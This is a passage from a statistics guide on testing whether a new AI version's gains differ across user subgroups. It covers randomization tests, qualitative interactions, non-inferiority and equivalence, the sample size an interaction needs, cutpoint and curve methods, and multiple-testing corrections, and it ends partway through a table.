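1. Assume that every user gains the same amount, say 20 points.
2. Work out each user's score in the other arm, by subtracting 20 from the scores in the new version's arm and adding 20 to those in the old version's arm.
3. Shuffle the labels, give each user the score that belongs to the new label, recalculate the test statistic, and repeat to get a p-value.
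4. Do the same for every other plausible gain, taken from a 99.9% confidence interval, and keep the largest p-value. Add 0.001 for the chance that the interval misses the true gain.

Stopping after step 3 and using the estimated gain can make the p-value too small. In a simulated experiment with 200 people and a constant gain, this shortcut gave p = 0.09, while the full procedure gave 0.17 and the correct value was 0.16. In simulations with skewed outcomes and 100 people, the shortcut produced false alarms 11% to 15% of the time, compared with at most 5% for the full procedure.

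Ding and colleagues compare the distributions of outcomes in the two arms after removing the average gain, so their test can detect variation that no recorded characteristic explains. They applied it to vocabulary scores from an experiment on Head Start, an American preschool programme, with 3,586 children. The effects varied (p = 0.03), and still varied after the researchers allowed them to differ by age, dual-language learning and earlier academic skills (p = 0.003). Differences between those subgroups therefore did not explain all the variation, but the test cannot identify what else contributed. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) uses a similar search over plausible gains and predicts the outcomes with machine learning.

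The method does not suit yes-or-no outcomes such as task completion, because a single user cannot gain 4 percentage points. For these outcomes, the analyst can still shuffle the labels but divide the difference in gain by its robust standard error each time. Earlier proofs showed that such standardised tests work for average effects in large samples, even when individual effects vary. *Asymptotically robust permutation-based randomization confidence intervals for parametric OLS regression* extends these proofs to interactions between treatment and other characteristics. In large experiments, shuffling usually gives nearly the same result as the standard formula. For example, *Geometry based gene-expression signatures detect cancer treatment responders in clinical trials* reports an interaction p-value of 0.019 from 20,000 shuffles and 0.018 from the standard formula.

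The shuffling has to follow the same procedure as the real assignment. If the developer assigned users to versions, the analyst must shuffle users and keep all of each user's sessions together. Ding and colleagues shuffled within each Head Start centre because the experiment had assigned children within centres.

### Whether the new version is worse for anyone

The omnibus test shows that the gains differ between the four occupations, but not that the new version is worse than the old one for retired people, who may simply gain less than everyone else. When a new version is better for some groups and worse for others, statisticians call this a *qualitative interaction*. Gail and Simon published the standard test for it in 1985, with the null hypothesis that no two groups have true gains in opposite directions.

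The test starts by dividing each gain by its standard error and squaring the result:

| | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ standard error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 7 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Students | 5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Office workers | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Retired people | −4 | −1.8 | 3.3 |

The analyst then adds up the squares separately for the groups with positive gains (16.1) and those with negative gains (3.3), and takes the smaller total. A qualitative interaction requires some groups to gain and others to lose, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weaker side. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) describes the statistic as the shortest distance from the estimates to any pattern without a qualitative interaction, after allowing for the precision of each estimate. Here, the nearest such pattern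 has the retired people's gain at zero instead of −4.

For four groups, the smaller total has to exceed 5.4 to be significant at the 5% level, so a total of 3.3 falls well short. The threshold comes from the least favourable case, in which the new version greatly helps one group and makes no difference to the other three. Each of those three then has an even chance of a negative estimate, as in three tosses of a coin. The chances of one, two or three negative estimates are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The p-value uses these as weights for the chi-square probabilities with one, two and three degrees of freedom:

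3/8 × 0.069 + 3/8 × 0.191 + 1/8 × 0.346 = 0.14

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a software manual, gives the general formula and a one-sided version for a developer who only wants to know whether any group is worse off, regardless of whether others benefit. The one-sided version uses only the negative total. It must allow for all four true gains being zero, so the weights come from four coin tosses instead of three and the p-value rises to 0.21.

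If the developer had predicted harm to retired people before the experiment, a one-sided test in that group alone would have given p = 0.03. The Gail–Simon test gives a larger p-value because any of the four groups could have produced a negative estimate by chance.

When there are only two groups, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend concluding that the true effects have opposite signs if the estimates do and both are more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. In one variant of the language example, native speakers gained 6 points and non-native speakers lost 4, each with a standard error of 2.2. These estimates are 2.7 and 1.8 standard errors from zero, so the experiment shows a qualitative interaction, even though the loss alone had a two-sided p-value of 0.07.

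### Why the Gail–Simon test often misses harm

If retired people really lose 4 points, an experiment of this size has only about a 30% chance of a significant Gail–Simon test. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) explains why such low power is typical. The test can't have more power than the best test that uses only the harmed groups' data, and those groups are usually a small part of the experiment. In the paper's example, a trial has ten equal subgroups and 80% power to detect the average effect. If the treatment harms two of the groups by as much as it helps the average patient, the Gail–Simon test has at most 35% power, or at most 22% if it harms only one group that much.

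In one of Boos and colleagues' simulations with a true qualitative interaction, the ordinary interaction test was significant in 77% of trials and the Gail–Simon test in 4%. They worry that researchers who find a significant interaction will run the Gail–Simon test to see whether it matters, get a non-significant result and conclude that the interaction doesn't matter. They also point out that an interaction can matter even when no group is harmed. If half the groups gain a lot and the other half gain nothing, the average gain is a poor guide for both.

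More powerful tests exist, including one from Zhao, Small and Su (2017), *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*. In the occupation example, this test doubles the one-sided p-value for retired people (0.034), because the analyst looked at the data before choosing which direction to test. If there are several groups on one side, the analyst first combines their doubled p-values. The final p-value is the larger of the two sides' p-values, here 0.07 instead of 0.14.

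Different tests can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Gail and Simon's example was a breast-cancer trial that compared chemotherapy with and without tamoxifen. In one of four subgroups, the rate of disease-free survival after three years was 16 percentage points higher with one treatment. In the other three, it was 5 to 15 points higher with the other treatment. The textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* gives p = 0.0096 for the omnibus test and 0.088 for the Gail–Simon test. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, get 0.040 from the test of Zhao and colleagues. With a follow-up procedure, they also identify two subgroups in which the treatments have opposite effects, while the other two remain undecided. A developer who ran several tests and reported only the smallest p-value would be cheating, so the plan should name one test.

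### Showing that no group is much worse off

The null hypothesis of the Gail–Simon test is that no group is harmed while another benefits, and a small experiment will rarely reject it. A developer who wants to claim that the new version is safe to release for every group instead needs evidence against the hypothesis that at least one group is appreciably worse off, which requires a test of *non-inferiority* in every subgroup.

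The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept in any group. Suppose this is 3 points. A group passes if the lower end of its 90% confidence interval is above −3, which amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a standard error of 2.2, the lower end is 3.6 points below the estimate:

| | Gain (points) | Lower end of 90% interval | Above −3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 7 | 3.4 | Yes |
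| Students | 5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Office workers | 2 | −1.6 | Yes |
| Retired people | −4 | −7.6 | No |

The results for retired people are too imprecise for the developer to claim either that every group passes or that the new version harms anyone. Reporting only the non-significant Gail–Simon test would hide this imprecision.

The claim that *all* groups pass needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose the new version is worse for retired people by 3 points or more. The developer can make the false claim only if retired people pass their own test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring three other groups to pass as well can only lower that chance. Miller and colleagues use the same reasoning for their two-group rule. Earlier researchers had used a stricter threshold of 1.96 to correct for two tests, but 1.64 is enough because both estimates have to pass. A claim that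 *at least one* group passes does need a correction, because each extra group adds another chance of passing by luck.

The price is a loss of power. Suppose the new version truly adds 4 points for everyone, and each group's gain has a standard error of 2.2. One group then has a 94% chance of passing. If the groups are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 0.94 multiplied by itself once for each further group:

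| Number of groups | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 28% |

These figures assume that each new group adds 2,000 users. If the developer instead divides the original 8,000 users into ten groups, each standard error rises to about 3.5 points and the chance that all ten pass falls to about 1%. A developer who has to show safety in many small groups will need a much larger experiment or a wider margin, and should set the margin before seeing the results. If any group fails, the developer may want to list the groups that passed, but each group listed is a separate claim, so the argument against correcting for multiple tests no longer applies.

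### Showing that the gains are equal

As the language example showed, a non-significant interaction test is not evidence that the gains are equal. If native speakers truly gain 4 points more than non-native speakers, an experiment with 1,000 users per arm in each group has only about 25% power, so about three in four such experiments would find no significant difference. With 100 users per arm in each group, the standard error would be 9.7 points, and even an observed difference of 15 points would have a p-value of 0.12.

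*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* advises basing individual decisions on a trial's overall result when the interaction is not significant. This is a rule for making decisions with weak evidence, and a non-significant interaction is still not evidence that the effect is the same across subgroups.

To get evidence that the two groups' gains are equivalent, the developer has to decide in advance on the smallest difference in gain that would matter, called the *equivalence margin*. The developer can then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that native speakers gain more by at least the margin, and one against the hypothesis that they gain less by at least the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the developer can treat the gains as equivalent. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on either side of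 zero, which is easier to check.

With a margin of 5 points, three experiments might give these results:

| Users per arm in each group | Difference in gain | 90% interval | Interaction test | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | −1.0 to 9.0 | p = 0.19 | No |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | p = 0.30 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 to 4.1 | p = 0.01 | Yes |

The first two experiments found no significant interaction, but only the second is evidence that the gains are nearly equal. In the third, the gains almost certainly differ, but by less than the developer considers important. Very large experiments often produce this result, since almost any real difference becomes significant with enough users.

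The experiment with 1,000 users per arm in each group could not have shown equivalence. Its 90% interval extends about 5.05 points on either side of the estimate, so it would cross the 5-point margin even if the estimated difference were zero. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gains are equal, the developer would need about 3,200 users per arm in each group, or roughly 13,000 in total.

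The margin should depend on what the developer would do about a difference. A margin of 5 points is generous when the overall gain is only 4, because a version that adds 6 points for native speakers and 2 for everyone else would count as equally good for both. A margin of 2 points would rule that out, but it would require about six times as many users, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

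## How many users are needed when the difference is weak or not monotone

An experiment large enough to detect a new version's overall gain is usually too small to detect a difference in gain between groups of users. If the groups are the same size, detecting a difference as large as the overall gain takes four times as many users, and detecting a difference half that large takes sixteen times as many. If the gain falls and then rises with age or experience, some common tests will miss this pattern no matter how many users take part.

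### Why a difference in gain needs more users

Suppose a developer splits N users equally between two versions and two language groups, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ in each of the four combinations. An average over n users has a squared standard error of σ²/n. The overall gain is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 users:

squared standard error of the overall gain = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

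The interaction is the difference between two gains, so it combines four averages, each over only N/4 users:

squared standard error of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the overall gain.

For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 puts 80% of estimates past that threshold. If the overall gain is 2.8 standard errors from zero, an interaction of the same size is only 1.4 of its own standard errors from zero, which gives 29% power. Brookes and colleagues found the same figure in their simulations. An interaction half as large is 0.7 standard errors from zero and has about 10% power.

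The number of users needed for 80% power is:

N = 7.85 × 16σ² / (difference in gain)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². In the language example, native speakers gain 6 points and non-native speakers gain 2, and σ² averages 0.235 over the four combinations. With 4,000 users, the experiment has 74% power to detect the overall gain of 4 points but about 26% power to detect the 4-point difference between the groups. The developer would need about 18,400 users for 80% power to detect that difference.

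In the next table, the overall gain stays at 4 points, which takes about 4,600 users to detect with 80% power. The difference between the two groups' gains varies.

| Gains of the two groups (points) | Difference | Difference ÷ overall gain | Users for 80% power | Multiple of 4,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 4,600 | 1 |
| 6 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 18,400 | 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 74,000 | 16 |
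| 4.4 and 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 461,000 | 100 |

These figures are for one test that the developer planned in advance, and correcting for several tests would raise them. Reducing σ² lowers them in proportion. The developer can reduce it by adjusting for past success or, in tests without users, by giving both versions the same questions.

### How large the difference is likely to be

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) made the factor of 16 well known. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect, which is a matter of arithmetic, but the factor also depends on a judgement that a typical interaction is about half the size of the overall effect. In a 2023 post, Gelman defends this judgement as a reasonable default for a treatment whose effect varies but is fairly stable, such as an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other.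 With effects of 10 and 30 the factor is 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1.

Brookes and colleagues also think small interactions are much more likely in practice than large ones. They warn that recruiting four times as many people, a common rule of thumb, will often not be enough.

The default suits a new version that is slightly better at most things, but not one that fixes a fault affecting only some users. Suppose the old version often garbled a script that 10% of users write in, and the new version raises their success rate by 20 points and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall gain is then only 2 points, and the developer needs about 18,800 users to detect it, but only about 2,100 to detect the 20-point difference between the groups. A developer should therefore base the sample size on what changed between the versions, or on the smallest difference that would affect a decision, instead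 of applying a fixed multiple.

Coding the groups as 0 and 1 in a regression can make an interaction seem to need fewer users than it does. The interaction's standard error is only about 1.4 times that of the coefficient for the new version, because that coefficient is the gain in the group coded 0 and is estimated from only half the users.

The blog Data Colada considers a different case, in which researchers have found an effect in one group and want to show that it is absent in another. The second study needs at least twice as many people as the first in each combination of group and treatment, and it has twice as many combinations, so it needs at least four times as many people in total. This agrees with the first row of the table. An experiment on native speakers alone needs about 1,150 users to detect their gain of 8 points, and showing that non-native speakers gain 8 points less takes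 4,600. If the effect is 70% smaller in the second group instead of absent, the second study needs about 800 people when the first had 100.

### Small subgroups

The calculation so far assumes two groups of equal size. If a share p of users belongs to one group and the arms are equal, the averages for that group cover pN/2 users each and the averages for the other group cover (1 − p)N/2. As *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* derives, adding the four squared standard errors gives:

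squared standard error of the interaction = 4σ² / (p(1 − p)N)

This is 1/(p(1 − p)) times the squared standard error of the overall gain. The factor is 4 for equal groups and about 11 when one group makes up 10% of users. For a 4-point difference in gain, the numbers are:

| Share in the smaller group | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Users for 80% power | Of whom in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 18,400 | 9,200 |
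| 20% | 6.3 | 28,800 | 5,800 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 51,200 | 5,100 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 97,100 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 101 | 466,000 | 4,700 |

The best design depends on which users are scarce. If non-native speakers are 10% of users but number in the millions, the developer can include every non-native speaker who signs in and one in nine native speakers. This makes the groups equal and reduces the total from 51,200 to 18,400, but it raises the number of non-native speakers required from 5,100 to 9,200. If only 6,000 are available, the developer should include all of them and add as many native speakers as possible. With fewer than about 4,600 non-native speakers, the estimate of their gain would be too imprecise no matter how many native speakers were added.

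A developer who deliberately includes more of one group has to weight each group by its real share of users when calculating the overall gain. Otherwise the overrepresented group's gain counts too much.

Overestimating the share of non-native speakers also reduces power. If the developer expects 10% and recruits 51,200 users, but only 5% are non-native speakers, power falls from 80% to about 53%. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* compares remedies for wrong guesses about a group's share in simulated trials, with 5,000 repetitions of each setting. Fixing the number of people from each group in advance kept power at 80% and false positives at 5%, but researchers may have to turn people away once one group is full, which delays the trial. Recalculating the sample size halfway through, from the results so far, improved power but did not always bring it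 back to 80%.

### Why significant results exaggerate weak differences

Low power makes a real difference easy to miss and makes significant estimates too large. In the language experiment with 4,000 users, the true difference in gain is 4 points, and the standard error of its estimate is 3.07 points. An estimate has to reach 1.96 × 3.07, or 6.0 points, to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.5 times the true difference.

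The next table shows how this changes with the number of users, when the true difference is 4 points and the groups are equal.

| Users | Power | Smallest significant estimate (points) | Average significant estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 11% | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 26% | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 18,400 | 80% | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The averages cover only estimates in the right direction. With 1,150 users, about one significant result in 28 would wrongly suggest that non-native speakers gain more. The first row has the same power as Gelman's example, in which the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect.

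The exaggeration can also make the next experiment too small. Suppose the developer finds a significant difference of 8 points with 4,000 users and plans a second experiment with 80% power to detect 8 points. The formula gives 4,600 users. But if the true difference is 4 points, the second experiment has only 29% power and will probably fail to confirm a real difference. Planning for the smallest difference that matters avoids this problem because that difference does not depend on the first estimate.

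Gelman concludes that researchers with experiments of ordinary size should stop looking for significant interactions and accept that their estimates are uncertain. That is good advice for a developer exploring why a version did well. But a developer deciding whether to withhold the version from some users still needs a rule, and should know before the experiment starts how often that rule will miss a difference that matters. In either case, publishing the estimate and its interval whether or not the result is significant avoids the exaggeration caused by reporting only significant results.

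### A gain that falls and then rises

The gain from a new version may not consistently rise or fall with an ordered trait such as age, income or experience. For example, the version might help novices because it explains more, and experts because it can handle harder tasks, while people in between notice little change.

Suppose the developer divides users into three equal age bands, and the gain is 6 points for the youngest, 0 for the middle band and 6 for the oldest, or 4 points overall. A *linear trend test* checks whether the gain rises or falls steadily with age. With three equally spaced bands, it compares the oldest band's gain with the youngest band's. That difference is 6 − 6 = 0, so the test will be significant in 5% of experiments, its false positive rate, whether the developer has a thousand users or a million.

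An omnibus test can detect this pattern. With N users in total, each band has N/6 users per arm. Using 0.24 for σ², its value at a success rate of 60%, the squared standard error of each band's gain is 2 × 0.24/(N/6), or 2.88/N. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract the average gain of 4 points from the three true gains, which leaves 2, −4 and 2 points.
2. Square these distances as proportions and add them: 0.02² + 0.04² + 0.02² = 0.0024.
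3. Divide by the squared standard error of each gain: 0.0024 / (2.88/N) = N/1,200.

The result, called the *noncentrality*, measures how far apart the true gains are relative to sampling error. An omnibus test of three groups has two degrees of freedom and needs a noncentrality of 9.63 for 80% power. The developer therefore needs about 11,600 users (9.63 × 1,200).

A developer who expects a dip in the middle can test for it directly by comparing the average gain of the two outer bands with the gain of the middle band. The true value of this *contrast* is 6 points and its squared standard error is (¼ + ¼ + 1) × 2.88/N, or 4.32/N. Its noncentrality is 0.06² / (4.32/N), which is again N/1,200. But a test of a single contrast has one degree of freedom and requires a noncentrality of only 7.85, so about 9,400 users are enough. With 4,000 users, the test of this contrast has 45% power, the omnibus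 test 35% and the trend test 5%.

Aiming the test at a particular shape risks guessing the shape wrong. In the last column below, the gain varies about as much between the bands, but it falls steadily.

| Test | Users for 80% power, gains of 6, 0 and 6 | Users for 80% power, gains of 7.5, 4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | No number is enough | 9,200 |
| Outer bands against the middle | 9,400 | No number is enough |
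| Omnibus | 11,600 | 11,300 |

The omnibus test needs about 23% more users than a contrast that matches the true pattern, a modest increase for a test that can detect either shape. The increase grows with the number of bands, since each band adds a degree of freedom. With ten bands and the same variation between them, the omnibus test needs about twice as many users as a contrast that matches the pattern exactly. Choosing the contrast after seeing which band did worst does not reduce the number of users needed, because it produces extra false positives.

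### Splitting at a cutpoint

Many analysts split users into two age groups at the median. In the example with gains of 6, 0 and 6, each half contains the youngest or oldest band plus half of the middle band, so both halves have an average gain of 4 points. The median split therefore misses the dip, as the trend test does.

A median split wastes information even when the gain changes steadily, because it treats someone just above the median the same as the oldest user. If users are spread evenly over the range of the characteristic, a test based on the split needs a third more users than one that fits a straight line to the gain.

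Splitting users into four equal groups at the *quartiles* can reveal a dip. With the same gains, and age measured by each user's rank from youngest to oldest, the four groups gain 6, 2, 2 and 6 points. An omnibus test on them needs about 26,200 users, more than twice as many as with three bands. The second and third quarters mix users who gain nothing with users who gain 6 points, which makes the dip look smaller. The three bands needed fewer users because their boundaries happened to fall exactly where the gain changed, which a developer would rarely know.

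Searching the data for the best boundary is much worse. Haller, Ulm and Hapfelmeier (2019), in *A Simulation Study Comparing Different Statistical Approaches*, simulated medical trials in which the treatment effect did not depend on the patient characteristic. In each trial, they tried every cutpoint that left at least 10% of patients on each side, kept the one with the strongest interaction, and tested it as if they had chosen it beforehand. The interaction was significant in 40% to 54% of the trials. Larger trials did not reduce the problem. Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about as often.

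An informal search has the same effect. In an invented example from Data Colada, a researcher disappointed by a p-value of 0.14 splits the sample at the median of the father's age and gets 0.048. The blog's guess is that such searching is the most likely reason so many small studies report interactions.

The choice of cutpoint can determine whether an interaction is significant. Royston and Sauerbrei (2008), in *Interactions*, used data from a real trial to examine whether the effect of tamoxifen, a hormonal treatment for breast cancer, depends on the level of oestrogen receptors in the tumour. Earlier studies gave good reason to expect that it does. The researchers tried all 21 whole-number cutpoints from 0 to 20, the range that doctors consider relevant. The interaction was significant at only two, 0 and 8.

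This may be because, among the 12% of patients with no receptors, those on tamoxifen did worse, while in every group with some receptors they did better. A cutpoint of 0 separates the patients with no receptors from the rest, and a slightly higher one groups them with patients who seem to benefit. An AI developer could see the same instability when splitting users by how much English they write, if the new version fails mainly for people who write none.

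### Fitting a curve to the gain

Analysts can avoid cutpoints by letting the gain change smoothly with age. The simplest way is to add the product of version and age to the regression, which models the gain as a straight line in age. The test then has one degree of freedom. This test is the best choice when the gain's true relationship with age is close to a straight line, but it cannot detect a symmetric dip.

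Adding the product of version and age squared lets the line bend once. The analyst tests both products together, with two degrees of freedom. For the dip with abrupt edges, this test needs about 23,400 users, compared with 11,600 for the omnibus test on three bands. If the gain instead follows a smooth U-shaped curve with the same amount of variation, the test with age squared needs about 11,600 users and the omnibus test needs 23,400.

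A *spline* is more flexible because it joins several short curves into one smooth line. The curves meet at chosen ages, called *knots*. The analyst adds the spline terms and their products with version to the model, then tests all the products together. More knots allow more complicated shapes but add degrees of freedom, so the plan should fix the number and positions of the knots in advance.

With *fractional polynomials*, the analyst instead chooses from a small set of curves. *Investigating treatment-effect modification by a continuous covariate in IPD meta-analysis* (Sauerbrei and Royston, 2022) lists the eight permitted powers as −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 stands for the logarithm. A first-degree curve, or FP1, uses one power and always rises or always falls. A second-degree curve, or FP2, uses two and can change direction once. There are 8 possible FP1 curves and 36 FP2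 curves. The characteristic has to be positive, so the analyst may need to add a constant to it first.

Royston and Sauerbrei's method for interactions is called *multivariable fractional polynomials for interaction*, or MFPI. Applied to age and two versions, its original form works like this:

1. Find the pair of powers that best describes how the outcome changes with age, assuming that the gain is the same at every age.
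2. Keep those powers but fit a separate curve in each arm.
3. Test whether separate curves fit better than two parallel ones. With FP2 curves, the test has two degrees of freedom.
4. Subtract the old version's curve from the new version's and plot the result against age, with a confidence interval.

The last step gives a *treatment-effect plot*, which shows the estimated gain at each age. If the gain doesn't depend on age, the line is flat. Royston and Sauerbrei advise checking the curve by estimating the effect in about four separate subgroups, because a flexible model can produce an artefact. They found that characteristics with a few extreme values are a common source of false interactions. Earlier chatbot use is probably such a characteristic, since a few people send far more messages than everyone else.

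A more flexible curve can weaken the evidence for an interaction even when its shape looks right. Royston and Sauerbrei (2012), in *Handling interactions in Stata, especially with continuous predictors*, analyse a trial of interferon in 347 patients with kidney cancer, where the benefit seemed to shrink as the white cell count rose. A straight-line interaction gave a chi-square statistic of 8.13 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.004). An FP2 curve gave 8.19 with two (p = 0.017). The curve fitted the change in effect hardly any better than the line, so the extra degree of freedom made the result less significant. The four-group check supported a steady change. The hazard ratio (the death rate with interferon divided by the rate with the comparison treatment) rose from 0.50 in the lowest quarter of white cell counts to 0.67, 0.86 and 1.24 in the others. But white cell count was the only one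 of nine characteristics to show an interaction, and Royston and Sauerbrei recommend a stricter threshold, such as 1%, for searches of this kind.

### Overlapping subgroups

The *subpopulation treatment effect pattern plot*, or STEPP, estimates the effect in a series of overlapping subgroups. With 1,000 users in order of age, the analyst might start with the youngest 200, then drop the youngest 100 and add the next 100, and so on. A plot of the gains in the nine resulting subgroups shows where the new version helps most, without assuming that the gain follows a particular curve.

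Neighbouring subgroups share half their users, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and a smooth-looking hump can easily be noise. The test has to allow for this overlap, usually by shuffling. The result also depends on subgroup size, because large subgroups blur a narrow dip and small ones give imprecise estimates. The analyst should choose the size in advance, as with the knots of a spline.

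### How the methods perform in simulations

Two groups of researchers have compared these methods on simulated trials, where the true pattern is known. Royston and Sauerbrei tested 21 methods on continuous outcomes and published the false positive rates in 2013 and the power in 2014. They used two sample sizes and two characteristics, one with a well-behaved distribution and one with a badly skewed distribution. Several methods gave too many false positives. Royston and Sauerbrei recommended FP1-flex3, a flexible form of MFPI with FP1 curves, unless there is a good reason to expect the effect to change direction, in which case they recommended FP2 curves.

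Royston and Sauerbrei had invented the method they recommended. Haller and colleagues, who had no part in developing any of the methods they compared, set out to run a neutral test. They simulated trials in which 250, 500 or 1,000 patients were randomly assigned to two treatments, and measured the time until an event such as death. Follow-up ended before the event for about 25% of patients in some trials and about 67% in others. With six patterns of treatment effect, this made 36 combinations, and they simulated 1,000 trials for each.

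The table gives the percentage of 1,000-patient trials with a significant interaction, at the lower rate of loss to follow-up. In the "steady" pattern, the hazard ratio rises from 1 to 2.1 across the range of the characteristic. In the "late" pattern, it stays near 1 for most patients and rises to 2.9 at the top of the range. In the "hump" pattern, it is about 0.7 at both ends and 1.7 in the middle, so one treatment is better at the ends and the other is better in the middle.

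| Method | No interaction | Steady | Late | Hump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median split | 5% | 70% | 47% | 6% |
| Quartiles | 4% | 66% | 71% | 74% |
| Straight line | 5% | 84% | 76% | 6% |
| MFPI with FP2 curves | 6% | 75% | 88% | 46% |
| STEPP | 4% | 55% | 69% | 62% |
| Local estimates (LPLB) | 4% | 61% | 83% | 75% |
| MFPI with FP1-flex3 | 10% | 83% | 94% | 51% |
| "Optimal" cutpoint | 46% | 97% | 99% | 98% |

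The local partial-likelihood bootstrap (LPLB) estimates the effect around several values of the characteristic, giving more weight to patients near each value, and compares these estimates with a constant effect. The high figures for the "optimal" cutpoint in the last row are worthless, because this method also finds an interaction in almost half the trials that have none.

Fitting a straight line worked best for the steady pattern but was useless for the hump, as expected from the age example. Quartiles and LPLB worked best for the hump, but they also needed large trials. Each detected the hump about 42% of the time with 500 patients and less than 25% of the time with 250.

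MFPI with FP2 curves did badly on the hump, although an FP2 curve can bend. This is probably because MFPI first chooses the powers while assuming that the treatment effect is constant. In this scenario, risk was lowest in the middle with one treatment and highest in the middle with the other. The two patterns nearly cancel when the treatments are combined, which leaves little to guide the choice of powers. An AI developer might have less trouble if success varied with age in a similar way in both arms.

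The two sets of simulations gave different false positive rates for FP1-flex3. Haller and colleagues report that the rate in the 2013 study was 5% to 7% in most scenarios, rising to 20% for some complex patterns with a skewed characteristic. In their own simulations, it was 8% to 14%. The rate is inflated because FP1-flex3 can choose different powers for the models with and without an interaction, which the usual test does not allow for. The rate was 4% to 7% when the powers matched and 14% to 24% when they differed. Haller and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse for survival times than for continuous outcomes. Until someone checks FP1-flex3 for yes-or-no outcomes such as task success, a developer would be safer with the original FP2 form or a simpler method.

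These simulations included only one hump, which was symmetrical and centred on the median. This is the worst case for a median split or a straight line. Both would have some power if the hump were nearer one end. The shape also suits quartiles, because the two middle quarters share the peak.

Haller and colleagues recommend methods designed for continuous characteristics instead of cutpoints. In their small and moderate trials, a straight-line test generally had the most power when the effect only rose or only fell across the range. The developer of a new AI version should first ask whether there is a plausible reason for people in the middle of the range to gain least or most. Without such a reason, the straight-line test is the best main test. Otherwise, the plan could name an omnibus test on four groups or a joint test of age and age squared. If the gain is a straight line in age, the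 joint test still works reasonably well but needs 23% more users than the straight-line test.

### Combining several experiments

When no single experiment can be large enough, researchers can combine several experiments on the same question. Sauerbrei and Royston combined eight randomised trials of chemotherapy, with 5,727 breast-cancer patients who were also taking tamoxifen, to test whether the effect of chemotherapy depended on the level of oestrogen receptors. When the trials were tested separately, only one gave a significant interaction (p = 0.008), and the p-values in the others ranged from 0.09 to 0.87. A reader who simply counted significant results would have concluded that there was probably no interaction.

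Sauerbrei and Royston instead estimated a treatment-effect curve in each of the eight trials and averaged the curves at every receptor level, giving more weight to more precise estimates. They concluded that the combined data clearly showed an interaction, and a test on the pooled data gave p = 0.02. Averaging the curves also removed the need for a common cutpoint, although the trials' patient mixes differed greatly.

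A developer can do the same with experiments that compare the same two versions in different countries or products. The combined estimate has to include every experiment, not just those that looked promising. Combining experiments on successive releases is riskier, because each experiment compares a different pair of versions. The average would describe how releases have tended to affect the two groups, and the newest version may differ.

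## Testing many subgroups at once

The sample sizes given so far are for a single test that the developer planned in advance. Most developers record many user characteristics, and testing each one takes little effort once the experiment is over. But every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a new version helps everyone equally and the developer runs 20 independent interaction tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of the time, at least one test gives a false positive.

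The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the *family*.

### Which tests belong to the family

Analysts can easily run 20 tests without noticing. Comparing groups on five characteristics, with two outcomes (such as task completion and satisfaction) and two scales (percentage points and odds ratios), takes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 tests. These tests use the same users, so they are not independent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore below the 64% expected for independent tests, but still well above 5%.

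Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, define the family of tests by the question being asked. If a developer has named several characteristics that might affect the gain, the family contains the interaction tests for all of them, and it grows if the developer considers several outcomes. As a rule of thumb, a test belongs in the family if the developer would have announced its result had it been significant, so tests that an analyst ran but never wrote up usually count.

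Deciding which tests to correct together is harder across successive releases. A developer who tests a single characteristic on each of 20 releases also has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and no theorem determines whether those 20 tests form a family. If the developer makes a separate decision about each release, correcting within each release limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per decision. But if an article is about the one release in 20 that "left older users behind", its claim was selected from 20 tests, so the correction should cover all of them.

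### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose the developer tests ten characteristics and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Five are below 0.05. The table shows the threshold that each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
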